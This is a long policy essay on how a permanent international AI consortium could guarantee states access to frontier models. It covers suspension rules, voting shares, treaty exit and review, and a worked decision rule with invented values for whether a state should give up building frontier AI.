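Some states could threaten to withhold equipment that the consortium needs to make new chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. It also has 90 per cent of the market for an older type, according to AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj summarises Judith Dada's proposal for a coalition that would trade such strengths for access to American models. Besides the Netherlands, it would include South Korea for memory chips, Japan for chip-making equipment, Canada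 and Norway for energy, Germany for industrial data and Britain for skilled people.

The United States has ways to weaken this threat. Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* explains that American export rules can reach foreign products made with American technology. A bill introduced in Congress in April would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American controls on sales to China. If they refused, the rules would cover any machine with even one American component, including nearly everything ASML makes. guywj's *The Limits of Leverage* adds that the Netherlands depends on the United States for finance, cloud computing and military protection. Washington could also break up a coalition by making separate deals with its members.

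Using the leverage tends to destroy it, because the customer starts looking for a substitute; guywj compares it to a bee sting. Withholding new machines also works slowly, since a consortium can keep using the chips it has, whereas a state that loses hosted access is affected the same day. Withholding repairs would take effect sooner. *Challenges to Chokepoints* treats ASML as the most promising case, so if even ASML gives its government little influence, other middle powers can expect less.

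This does not protect most states. A coalition could help them by promising to treat a cut-off of any recipient as a cut-off of its own members, or by promising to sell chips to the state that was cut off. The promise to sell chips may be the more serious threat, because the consortium needs the coalition's members to refuse chips to anyone who tries to build frontier AI. The members would have to agree on these promises early. Aarne and Petrie expect states that are behind in AI to lose bargaining power as the leaders pull further ahead.

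### When the consortium may cut a state off

A guarantee with no exceptions would be impossible to enforce against a state that cheated. The treaty should list the grounds for suspension: training above the limit, stealing weights, using the models to attack another state, or persistently obstructing inspectors. The list should exclude trade disputes, a change of government and any condition that a member's parliament adds later. An unpaid bill should lead to a claim for the debt and cuts in non-essential service.

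The supplier should not judge its own case, though Forethought's draft would let it. A standing panel would be fairer if the consortium chose a third of its members, the recipients chose a third and the two groups agreed on the rest. Some panellists would need clearance to see secret evidence. An unresolved question about a state's conduct should not count as a breach, though it can under the IAEA fuel bank's rules.

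If a danger were too urgent for a hearing, the consortium could immediately block the accounts or abilities involved. It would have to show the panel its evidence, and the block would expire after seven days unless the panel extended it. Only the panel could suspend a whole country. If the panel's members failed to agree, the service would continue.

During a dispute, hospitals, water and power systems, emergency services and basic cyber defence should continue to receive as much service as they used on average over the previous year. The reserve could provide it if the consortium refused. This guaranteed service still needs a cap, because a state under investigation could use the answers to train its own model. At a million requests a day, the state would need five months to collect as many exchanges as Alibaba allegedly took from Claude in three months, so the panel should decide well before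 five months have passed.

Even if the panel finds that the state broke the treaty, its patients will still need hospitals. The minimum service could continue for another year under closer monitoring, while the state moves the systems that rely on it to older models that it can run itself.

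## Governing a supplier that has no rival

An access guarantee can oblige the consortium to keep supplying models, but someone still has to decide how those models behave and on what terms states can use them. Today, each AI company decides which models to release, which requests they should refuse, how long to keep users' data and what to charge. A customer who dislikes one company's choices can go to another. A recipient state could not switch suppliers or build a frontier model of its own, so it would need a formal say in the consortium's decisions.

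### What the consortium would decide for everyone

Developers write a document, often called a model spec or constitution, that describes how a model should behave, and they train the model to follow it. The document influences what the model tells a pupil about a disputed border, whether it will mock a head of state, and what it says about contraception. Under a monopoly, one document would apply in every country.

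The treaty could limit the shared rules to a few matters, such as help with biological weapons, and let each state or local company choose the rest. That would suit countries with different laws and religions, but it would also let a government make the model praise the ruling party. The consortium would have to decide how much local control to allow, which is also a decision about values.

The consortium would also decide how long to keep users' requests, who may read them and whether to train new models on them. Requests from companies and ministries worldwide would be valuable training data, so recipients could reasonably ask for payment or for the right to refuse that use.

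Price creates a conflict of interest because the consortium's members own the service as well as use it. Suppose the United States holds 52 per cent of the equity but does only 30 per cent of the spending, and a price rise brings in an extra $100 billion of profit without reducing use. American users pay $30 billion more, but the United States receives $52 billion, so it gains $22 billion. A recipient state with 1 per cent of the spending and 0.1 per cent of the equity pays $1 billion more and gets back $100 million. An owner whose share of the profits exceeds its share of the spending may therefore want a higher price.

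### Who could pass or block a decision

Forethought's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" allocates votes by equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent, the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, and states in good standing 10 per cent, with 23 per cent available to later buyers. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone.

Major decisions need a two-thirds majority. They include the choice of company to build the AI, limits on the model spec, the timing of deployment, the release of weights, judgements about good standing, enforcement, and amendments to the treaty. The list leaves out prices, user data, permission to train above the compute limit, and changes to the limit itself. Read literally, the draft would let the United States lower the limit for everyone, or license an American company to exceed it while refusing a Korean one.

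Forethought gives two versions of the two-thirds rule. In the proposal's summary, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine). The draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. The table assumes that governments buy the whole 23 per cent and that all equity carries votes.

| Coalition | Votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision, draft treaty | Major decision, summary |
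|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | Passes | Can block | Can block |
| All nine founders | 67% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| United States and all buyers | 75% | Passes | Passes | Needs five more founders |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Fails | Can block | Can block |
| Buyers and states in good standing | 33% | Fails | Cannot block | Cannot block |
| The eight other founders | 15% | Fails | Cannot block | Any four can block |

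The difference between the two versions matters most to the smaller founders. Under the summary's rule, Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and South Korea could together block a model's deployment, but under the draft treaty they would need help from buyers or recipients. A government invited to become a founder should find out which rule applies before it invests.

Recipients are in a weak position under both. Even if every buyer sided with them, they would fall a third of a percentage point short of the share needed to block a change. The founders could therefore amend the treaty and cut the recipients' benefits without any recipient's consent.

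The American position could be stronger still. Companies may buy equity but cannot vote with it, and the draft does not say whether their shares count towards the total. If only voting shares count, and companies hold the whole 23 per cent or nobody has bought it yet, the United States has

52 ÷ (52 + 15 + 10) = 67.5 per cent,

which is enough to pass major decisions alone under the draft treaty. This could happen at the start, because Forethought would sell the 23 per cent in stages, and the early decisions would include the first model spec. Other governments would have to buy just over 1 per cent to take the American share below two-thirds.

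It is also unclear whether the recipients' 10 per cent carries votes, since Forethought lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. If it doesn't, the United States starts with 78 per cent of the votes (52 ÷ 67), and other governments would have to buy more than 11 per cent.

Recipients would probably have no seat on the board either, because only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment get one. The formula for dividing the reserved equity would give India the largest share of any state, about 0.9 per cent. Forethought admits that its choice of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible one, because the likely alternative is American domination without any partners.

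A drafter could keep these shares and still protect recipients by giving them a vote on certain matters. A price rise, a lower compute limit, a change to the data rules or an amendment affecting access would need approval from a majority of recipient states as well as the consortium. Intelsat's assembly, in which each state had one vote, is a partial precedent. The consortium should still be able to withdraw a dangerous model without waiting for a vote.

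### Objections to a lasting monopoly

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that merging Western AI development into one project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Forethought's later plan for an international project leans toward centralizing development, but still lists concentration of power among its main concerns.

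The 2024 paper assumes that China would keep its own programme and race harder in response. A worldwide ban that China obeyed would end that race, so the objection about racing does not apply to a global monopoly. The objection about power applies even more strongly, because no Chinese competitor would remain.

A single project would command more resources than any one company has now and would work more closely with its host government. Without competitors, it could keep its best systems for itself, and a small group with sole use of them might be able to seize power. In the later plan, Forethought replies that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than one country, because its members fear one another and will insist on safeguards, such as splitting control of the weights among the founders. This is a fair answer for the founders, but these safeguards protect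 recipients only while the founders disagree. If all nine want higher prices or an advantage for their own companies, their checks on one another don't help anyone else.

Outside scrutiny would also weaken, because there would be no competitors with a reason to examine the consortium's models and publicise their faults. Forethought would forbid the consortium to make its AI loyal to any single country or person, but the 2024 paper warns that a single project could probably hide such a loyalty more easily, because fewer independent experts could find it. A ban on frontier research would reduce their number further. Recipients could ask for a testing institute with full access to training records and a director whom they help to appoint, but its staff would still depend on the consortium for everything they examined.

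Monopolies also tend to improve slowly, because they lack the competition that pushes companies to sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money. An international project would probably be more bureaucratic too. Supporters of a monopoly want some of this slowness. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, explains that a developer with rivals close behind has less room to pause and test new safeguards. But a user can welcome slower progress towards dangerous abilities and still want faults fixed quickly, and a monopoly also reduces the pressure to fix them.

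Some competition could survive inside the monopoly. Under Forethought's proposal, the consortium would hire one or more companies to develop the AI, and two contractors with competing models would have a reason to expose each other's mistakes. But they would be trying to please the consortium, not its users. The 2024 paper also suggests letting many companies fine-tune the project's models and compete to sell access. That could produce better service in more languages, but it would have less effect on prices. If the consortium charges resellers $80 for something they sell at $100, competition between them can save the customer at most $20. The paper concedes that these arrangements would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so the project could abandon them more easily.

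A single fault at a sole supplier can also affect everyone at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals in many countries. If an AI supplier has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure each year, that is also the chance that everyone loses service when there is only one supplier. With four suppliers that fail independently, the chance that all fail in the same year is one in 100 million.

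The average number of users affected by a failure is the same with one supplier or four, but with four, affected users can nearly always switch to another. Real suppliers use similar data, methods and chips, so their failures would overlap and this advantage would be smaller. The consortium could recover part of it by keeping two separately trained models in service, if its members were willing to pay for both.

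### Review, amendment and exit

All these faults would be easier to accept if the monopoly had an end date, because states could expect to renegotiate. If it is permanent, the founders' governments will change many times, perhaps into ones the first recipients would never have trusted, and the people outside the consortium who know how to build frontier models will retire.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a fixed term. Article X required its parties to meet 25 years after it took effect in 1970 and decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for a further fixed period. This gave states without nuclear weapons some bargaining power. In May 1995 the parties agreed, without a vote, to extend the treaty indefinitely. In the same package, they agreed to strengthen the reviews held every five years, complete a ban on nuclear tests by 1996 and pursue further disarmament. They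 also adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

The promises made in 1995 had mixed results. A test-ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never taken effect, and the Middle East still has no nuclear-weapon-free zone. The United States and Russia did cut their arsenals heavily, though not only because of those promises. Goodman (2026) reports in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue. In 2015 it was the Middle East zone, and in 2026 it was Iran. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, describes continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

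After the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was extended indefinitely in 1995, states without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it lapse. The nuclear powers might have disappointed them even if that threat had remained. Still, states that receive AI should expect little from a review conference that can only issue statements.

The NPT has no end date, but a party can still leave. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, reversed its decision before the notice period ended, and announced its withdrawal again in 2003. Many parties do not recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

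Treaties without an end date often allow withdrawal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives the Biological Weapons Convention and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left in 2002, as examples. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally bars a state from leaving unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state can also cite a fundamental change of circumstances as grounds for leaving, but normally only if the parties did not foresee the change. That argument would be hard to make about AI, because the signatories would all expect rapid change.

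Finke recommends that an agreement to limit AI end after five years unless its parties accept conditions for relaxing it or extend it by two years. States could withdraw earlier on four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no state outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. A monopoly that covered every capable state would meet that condition, but its members would give up the right to withdraw permanently instead of for five years.

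A permanent AI treaty could still leave room for change:

| Rule | What states could change | Effect on the monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that only make recommendations | Nothing directly | Stays permanent |
| Binding reviews of the terms | Price, data rules, share of compute, the compute limit | Stays permanent |
| Amendments that need recipients' consent | Any clause | Lasts unless both sides agree to end it |
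| Exit if the consortium breaks the access guarantee | The injured state's ban on building | Lasts while the consortium keeps its word |
| Exit for extraordinary events | The departing state's ban on building | Lasts until a capable state leaves |
| A fixed term with renewal | Everything | No longer permanent |

Binding reviews would give recipients bargaining power only if the consortium stood to lose something from a deadlock. If a review failed, the treaty could raise the recipients' share of compute by a tenth, or cut their price by a tenth, until the parties agreed. Freezing the compute limit would put more pressure on the consortium, but it could leave a dangerous capability within reach of more people.

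Letting states leave if the consortium breaches its guarantee of access fits a permanent bargain best, because the ban on building then lasts exactly as long as the guarantee. The arbitration panel would have to decide whether a breach had occurred, since a state could otherwise invent one in order to leave. A general right to leave after extraordinary events would protect states better, but the consortium could not then be very confident that its monopoly was permanent. A long notice period would soften this effect. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years' notice, which would give an AI consortium time to offer better terms.

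### Designs that give states more than access

Bostrom's Open Global Investment model would let people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. Bostrom is neutral on whether there should be one company or several. The host government could create a monopoly by licensing only one company and pressing other countries to ban its competitors.

Shares can give their owners a portion of the profits without much influence. In Bostrom's illustration, class A shares carry one vote each, class B shares ten and class C shares a thousand, but all carry the same right to profits. If investors worldwide hold 100 million class A shares and a few governments and founders hold 1 million class C shares, the small group receives 1 per cent of the profits and casts 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom would like profits and votes to be widely spread, but suggests reserving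 the shares with more votes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

Poor countries could buy few shares of any class. Bostrom accepts this, but compares open investment with what he sees as the realistic alternative, a national project owned equally by all Americans and by nobody else. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. World share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92, and the American project would score 0.96. By this measure, open investment would be slightly more equal than the American project, but still extremely unequal.

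Bostrom argues that existing law already protects shares and that wealthy people in the host country would oppose any seizure that cost them money. But a shareholder has no right to the service, as Iran discovered with Eurodif, and the host government could still restrict sales abroad. Bostrom thinks rivals such as China might keep their own programmes for this reason. He also intends the model for the years before superintelligence, not as a permanent settlement.

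A licence would let a capable state build frontier AI itself, which shares would not. Forethought's draft already allows training above the limit with the project's approval and oversight. A stronger version would entitle any state to a licence if an independent panel found that it met published conditions on security, inspection and the abilities of the finished model. The state would keep its engineers, and some experts outside the consortium would still be able to check its work. But the consortium would lose its strict monopoly, and thieves would have more sites to attack.

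Plan A, which the non-profit research group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, goes further. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as an attempt to slow AI down and spread power across more companies and countries. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out the plan, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, make AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders and delay superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox that its first principle is to buy time.

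*Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the two governments would control development without a monopoly. They would move nearly all AI chips into licensed data centres that each side could audit. Companies would keep training models there, but only up to a capability limit that both countries would raise together. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

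That estimate is one reason Plan A is temporary. The agreement might also collapse for political reasons, and dangerous AI might eventually need so little hardware that nobody could police it. The plan therefore aims to make AI safe within a decade or two, before the controls fail. A permanent monopoly would face the same pressures with no target date for making AI safe.

Plan A gives most governments little formal power. *Introducing Plan A* calls countries other than the United States and China "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI and a share of the wealth. Their main advantage over countries supplied by a monopoly is that they could buy from many competing developers, perhaps including their own.

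A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes between governments. In one scene of the scenario, the American and Chinese presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree to ban a training method. The critique also warns about surveillance, saying the plan would let at most 100,000 H100s' worth of computing run without any record of users' requests, while up to 100 billion H100s' worth would lack that protection.

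One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work with much more private computing, and that even loosely structured bargaining would improve on the present situation, and invited critics to propose a better structure. A permanent monopoly would need a better structure from the start, because its recipients would have no other developer to turn to while the governments argued.

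## Deciding whether a state should sign

A government that has negotiated the best terms it can must still decide whether those terms are worth more than the right to build frontier AI. Researchers have modelled a similar choice, in which one state stops competing in return for another's technology.

### A model of restraint in return for technology

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a race between two states. The leader starts with more knowledge of AI than the laggard. In each round, both states decide whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both. The leader then decides how much of its extra knowledge to share. The race ends when either state makes the discovery that gives it "transformative AI", and nobody knows in advance which discovery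 that will be. In every round after that, the winner gains and the loser suffers.

In the bargain they study, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard restarts research, both resume racing permanently. The leader gains because it is certain to win. The laggard gets technology that the leader has already tested, without paying for research. Accidents also become rarer, because only one state is experimenting.

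Whether the leader and the laggard both accept depends on the size of the gap between them. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, a laggard that is one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. If the laggard is three or more behind, the leader refuses to share, because it would probably win anyway. Both accept only when the gap is two. This "Goldilocks effect" depends on high stakes. When Stafford and Trager reduced the harm from losing the race to a quarter of its original value, the laggard would accept at any gap, but the leader no longer had enough reason to share.

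Whether the states race also depends on the everyday benefits of AI. If these are small, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up even without a deal. If they are very large, both states race whatever the gap between them. This second result is discouraging because real AI is already valuable long before any final breakthrough. More encouragingly, some bargains in the model still work even if the laggard can do research in secret or the leader can hide its discoveries.

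Stafford and Trager also consider a leader that shares no knowledge but pays the laggard to stay out of the race. They mention hosted access as another form of compensation but do not model it separately. It has the same weakness as payment, because the laggard learns little about building and falls further behind. Suppose the leader would stop paying once the gap reached ten discoveries, because the laggard could no longer catch up. At a gap of nine, the laggard expects the payments to end soon and would rather race while it still has a chance. The leader foresees this and stops paying at nine, so the laggard leaves at eight. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, so the deal never starts. This happens in the model when discoveries come quickly but the final one is a long way off. In other cases payment works, including some where sharing knowledge would not.

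A permanent monopoly would therefore remove the threat that makes the leader keep its word in this model. The consortium could preserve the threat by publishing its training methods after a few years, but then other states would remain able to break the monopoly. Without the threat, the treaty has to rely on outside penalties, which the model leaves out. The model also has only two players, who cannot attack or sabotage each other, and it omits the effects on third countries. Stafford and Trager accept that a total ban on research may be better for the most dangerous technologies.

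### Non-proliferation, verified limits or a monopoly

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares the main ways to govern AI that has military uses. Besides the three in the table, it covers one state or company getting so far ahead that it dominates everyone else.

| Regime | Who may build the most advanced AI | Main advantage | Main weakness |
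|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation with rules of use ("NPT+") | A few major powers | A strong precedent in nuclear weapons | The major powers may keep racing one another |
| Verified limits | Any state, up to a cap | Reduces the dangers of development itself | Needs intrusive inspection of major powers |
| International monopoly | One international body | Ends the race with less inspection | Concentrates power in one body |

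Emery-Xu and colleagues begin their case for a monopoly with the 1946 argument that inspection is easier if nobody has to judge what each project is for. Inspectors would only have to check that no one outside the international body had enough compute for a large training run. If larger projects keep gaining an advantage over smaller ones, the body's lead might by itself discourage competitors. Emery-Xu and colleagues also hope that a scientific body without armed forces could not easily dominate the world.

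Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms control treaties since 1868 and found no clear case in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful weapon that had no substitute. Britain and the United States, for example, could give up biological weapons because they had nuclear ones.

The monopoly has no successful precedent, since the 1946 plan failed. A group of states might capture the body and exclude the others, so poorer countries would have good reason to distrust it. A state would also worry about a rival cheating, because one successful violation could give the rival too great an advantage for anyone to retaliate. If even modest AI systems could help terrorists make biological weapons, the body's lead in AI would not be enough to prevent attacks, and inspectors would still have to search the whole world.

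A permanent monopoly's inspection advantage over verified limits would also gradually disappear, because inspectors would have to watch ever smaller sites as the compute threshold fell.

Emery-Xu and colleagues consider NPT+ the most feasible regime because it lets the major powers keep what they already have, but they say it is too early to know which regime would work best. A recipient state would give up building frontier AI under either NPT+ or a monopoly, and could be offered hosted access under both. But NPT+ would leave several powers with frontier AI, so a recipient cut off by one might be able to get access from another.

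They also note that governments accept limits more readily while they are unsure who would win a race. Together with the Goldilocks effect, this suggests that a capable state will get its best terms early, before the leader is confident of winning without it.

### A rule for the recipient

A recipient state can start from a simple comparison. Let *r* be the chance that its supply lasts, *A* the value of access, *D* the value of what it has left after a cut-off, and *B* the value of trying to build its own frontier AI. It should sign if

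*rA* + (1 − *r*)*D* ≥ *B*.

The values below are invented to show how the rule works. Access is worth 100 and a cut-off leaves the state with 20. If it tries to build, it has a 70 per cent chance of a programme worth 85 after costs and a 30 per cent chance of a failure worth 5, so *B* is 0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 5 = 61. The state should sign if

*r* ≥ (61 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20) ≈ 0.51.

If the chance of a permanent cut-off is 2 per cent a year, the supply has a 55 per cent chance of lasting 30 years, and signing is worth about 64. At 5 per cent a year, the chance of lasting that long falls to 21 per cent, and signing is worth about 37. On these figures, the state should accept the safer offer and refuse the riskier one. But it should refuse even the safer offer if it is looking more than 33 years ahead.

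Judging the offer by its thirtieth year leaves out the benefits of the first 29. If every year counts equally, the average chance of having access over the 30 years is about 75 per cent at the lower risk and 51 per cent at the higher one, so the riskier offer almost breaks even. The stricter thirtieth-year test makes more sense for a government that expects AI to matter much more later, or that could not recover if it lost access after closing its own programme.

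A good reserve model can help as much as a more reliable supplier. If the model raises *D* from 20 to 40, the required *r* falls from 0.51 to 0.35. If it raises *D* above 61, the state does better by signing even when certain to lose access.

The rule leaves out the catastrophe that restraint might prevent and any penalty for building. A fuller version is

*rA* + (1 − *r*)*D* + *S* ≥ *B* − *P*,

where *S* is the value to the state of the danger its own restraint removes, and *P* is the cost of sanctions or other penalties if it builds. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the state 1,000 and its programme would make one more likely by one percentage point. Then *S* is 10. If *P* is 15, the required *r* falls to 0.20, and the state should accept even the 5 per cent risk.

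Governments should estimate *S* and *P* separately, because they justify signing in different ways. *S* is a real benefit of signing, though it could be negative if joining strengthened a consortium that later abused its power. *P* favors signing only because it makes refusal worse. A government might reasonably sign under such pressure, but its signature would then be poor evidence that access had compensated it for giving up the right to build.

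The rule also assumes that the state either has full access or has lost it for good, but a consortium could instead suspend service for a month, raise the price or demand a concession. The average can also mislead a government that could not tolerate a cut-off, for example during a war. Such a government should insist on a higher *r* than the formula gives.

### Four kinds of state

The same rule gives different answers for different states. The values are again invented. The last column shows the highest yearly risk of a cut-off that each state could accept over 30 years.

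| State | *A* | *D* | *B* | Required *r* | Highest yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already able to build | 100 | 30 | 85 | 0.79 | 0.8% |
| Controls a chokepoint in the supply chain | 100 | 40 | 61 | 0.35 | 3.4% |
| Rich, without a chokepoint | 100 | 20 | 61 | 0.51 | 2.2% |
| Poor, unable to build | 40 | 10 | 5 | Any | Any |

China is the clearest example of a state that can already build frontier AI without the United States. It would need an extremely reliable supply of access to give up that ability. Its restraint would also reduce the danger more than most other states' would, so *S* could matter more to it than access does. Even if it feared a catastrophe enough to stop building, it might prefer a temporary halt by every state over a permanent monopoly run by its rivals. It would probably demand a founder's share of control.

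A state that controls a chokepoint in chip-making, such as the Netherlands, could use it to bargain for restored access, so its *D* is higher in the table. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace consider such leverage valuable in almost every future. But if the consortium learned to make the equipment itself, the state could lose this leverage while still being bound by its promise not to build. Its *D* would then fall to 20, and the required *r* would rise to 0.51. Before signing, such a state should use its leverage to get a founder's seat or a right to leave.

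How much a rich state without a chokepoint would gain from building frontier AI depends on its partners. Martinet and colleagues projected in November 2025 that the leading training run of 2028 would cost $6.6 billion and the leading chip cluster $20.6 billion. They thought no single middle-sized economy could afford to stay at the frontier, but several could together. Anton Leicht, a researcher at Carnegie, expects a full programme to cost much more, about $500 billion over four years for a group of allied democracies, according to Reed's summary of an interview.

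The 61 in the table is for a state with such partners. Building alone might be worth only 25, in which case the required *r* falls to 0.06 and the state should accept almost any offer. Each partner that signs therefore makes signing more attractive to the rest. The consortium could exploit this by approaching states one at a time, so rich states without a chokepoint would do better to negotiate as a group. Still, Chatham House says that siding with an AI superpower can be the most rational option for states with serious security threats or limited technical capacity, although they may have to accept its standards and have little room to act if its priorities change.

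A poor state seems to have the easiest decision, because it would be better off not trying to build even if its access were cut off. It gives up little by promising not to build, but its promise also adds little safety. In a related model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard with little capability does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

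For a poor state, however, the more realistic alternative to signing is buying from competing suppliers. Suppose this market is worth 35 to the state. With a 2 per cent yearly risk of a cut-off, the monopoly is worth about 26 to it after 30 years, and *r* would have to reach 0.83 for the monopoly to match the market. One poor state cannot preserve competition by refusing to sign, but a large group might if the consortium wanted universal support. If the monopoly is coming anyway, each poor state should sign and press for a low price and help with networks and training.

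### How the value of access could change

Winter-Levy's framework defines four scenarios by how fast the best AI improves and how far ahead it is of open or cheap alternatives. They are called "Adopt for Advantage", "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Chokepoint World". Chokepoint World is the future described earlier, in which progress is fast, the gap is large and the United States restricts access to the best systems.

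The table applies the rule to each combination for a rich state with partners, using more invented values.

| Progress | Gap to the alternatives | *A* | *D* | *B* | Required *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Small | 60 | 50 | 45 | Any |
| Fast | Small | 100 | 80 | 70 | Any |
| Slow | Large | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0.50 |
| Fast | Large (Chokepoint World) | 200 | 20 | 130 | 0.61 |

Where the gap is small, free models are nearly as good, so the state gains little from guaranteed access, loses little in a cut-off, and would find building a poor investment. In Chokepoint World, access and a successful programme are both worth far more, and the supplier has more to gain by threatening to withdraw access. The required *r* and the danger of a cut-off therefore rise together.

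The gap is currently small. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. The gap is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months in a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, published in September 2026, and six to seven months in cyber abilities, published in October.

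Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that open models trailed the frontier in cyber by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute warns that this does not show whether open models will match the large jump that two closed models made in April. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged one of the same open models, GLM-5.2, to be significantly less capable in cyber than the strongest closed American models. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, also cautions that a single number does not show which abilities the open models lack.

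For ordinary civilian work, a state that lost access to closed models today could still use open models that are only months behind and often cheaper. One of the institute's long cyber tests cost about $85 to run with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though neither open model got as far in the test as the newer Claude.

Today's gap is a poor basis for estimating *D* under a monopoly. The treaty would stop developers from publishing new frontier models, so after ten years the best open model might be ten years old. If the treaty also prevented distillation while the consortium kept improving its models, it would by design push the world towards Chokepoint World. Today's gap is better evidence of what a state would give up by signing, which is a market where losing one supplier is seldom a disaster.

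Even without a treaty, that market might not last. Martinet and colleagues expect governments to stop the release of open models with dangerous abilities, which would widen the gap. Hedlin reports that some AI safety experts predict a ban on open-weight models "before too long". A government that thinks this is likely should value staying outside the monopoly less.

### What access cannot supply

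Building may provide benefits that even a perfectly reliable supply does not. With the first set of values, a state certain of its access gains 100 by signing and 61 by building, so these benefits would have to be worth more than 39 to justify refusing. If the state faces a 2 per cent yearly risk of losing access over 30 years, signing leads by less than 3, and even modest benefits would make refusing the better choice.

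**Military independence.** Even if the access guarantee covered defence, the consortium could see how a recipient's armed forces used hosted models. Leicht's *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* argues that economic ties are enough to protect middle powers while AI is mainly civilian. If AI becomes important to security, they may need near-frontier systems to resist an attack just when the leading states are restricting them. A promise of protection from the consortium's members could help, as such promises have helped some states do without nuclear weapons, but the recipient would then depend on those members for defence as well as AI.

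**Domestic skills and industry.** People can learn a lot by using AI. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Forethought suggests that a significant share of AI's economic gains could go to countries other than the United States, because those countries have most of the complementary inputs. But a monopoly supplier could take more of those gains by raising its price, and a country that only adapted models would lose the ability to train new ones. Martinet and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers came from or worked in countries other than the United States and China. Those countries hope to attract such researchers back, but a ban would leave them with no frontier project to offer.

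A state that can build its own frontier AI also has more bargaining power if a supplier tries to use its dependence to extract concessions. In Reed's summary, Leicht warns that a dominant AI power might even want a weaker country's land. Forethought suggests that middle powers use frontier AI more widely, because AI companies would then lose more by cutting them off. That advice suits a market where a company could lose the business to a competitor. Under a monopoly, wider use would also make the customer more dependent, and the consortium's member governments might accept the lost sales in exchange for a political concession.

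**Equal status** has also mattered in the nuclear case, both to states that insisted on enrichment and in the negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Stafford and Trager recount that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed by the end of 1966 to ban transfers of nuclear weapons. States without these weapons objected to a permanent division into haves and have-nots, and the superpowers added guarantees about the peaceful benefits of nuclear energy before the UN General Assembly approved the text in June 1968. The historian Dane Swango disputes that this was a trade, arguing that the United States did not commit to helping states that renounced the bomb. Either way, the states that renounced it kept the right to build their own civilian nuclear industries. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that any arrangement that entrusts the most advanced AI to a few states can avoid dividing the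 international system.

A strong reply to all of this is that most states have none of these things in frontier AI today. According to a count Hedlin cites, developers in the United States produced 59 significant AI models in 2025 and those in China 35, while France and Britain produced one each. A country that already rents its best models from American companies does not become militarily dependent or lose a frontier industry by signing. It might gain influence, since a treaty could give it legal rights and a vote that it lacks as a customer.

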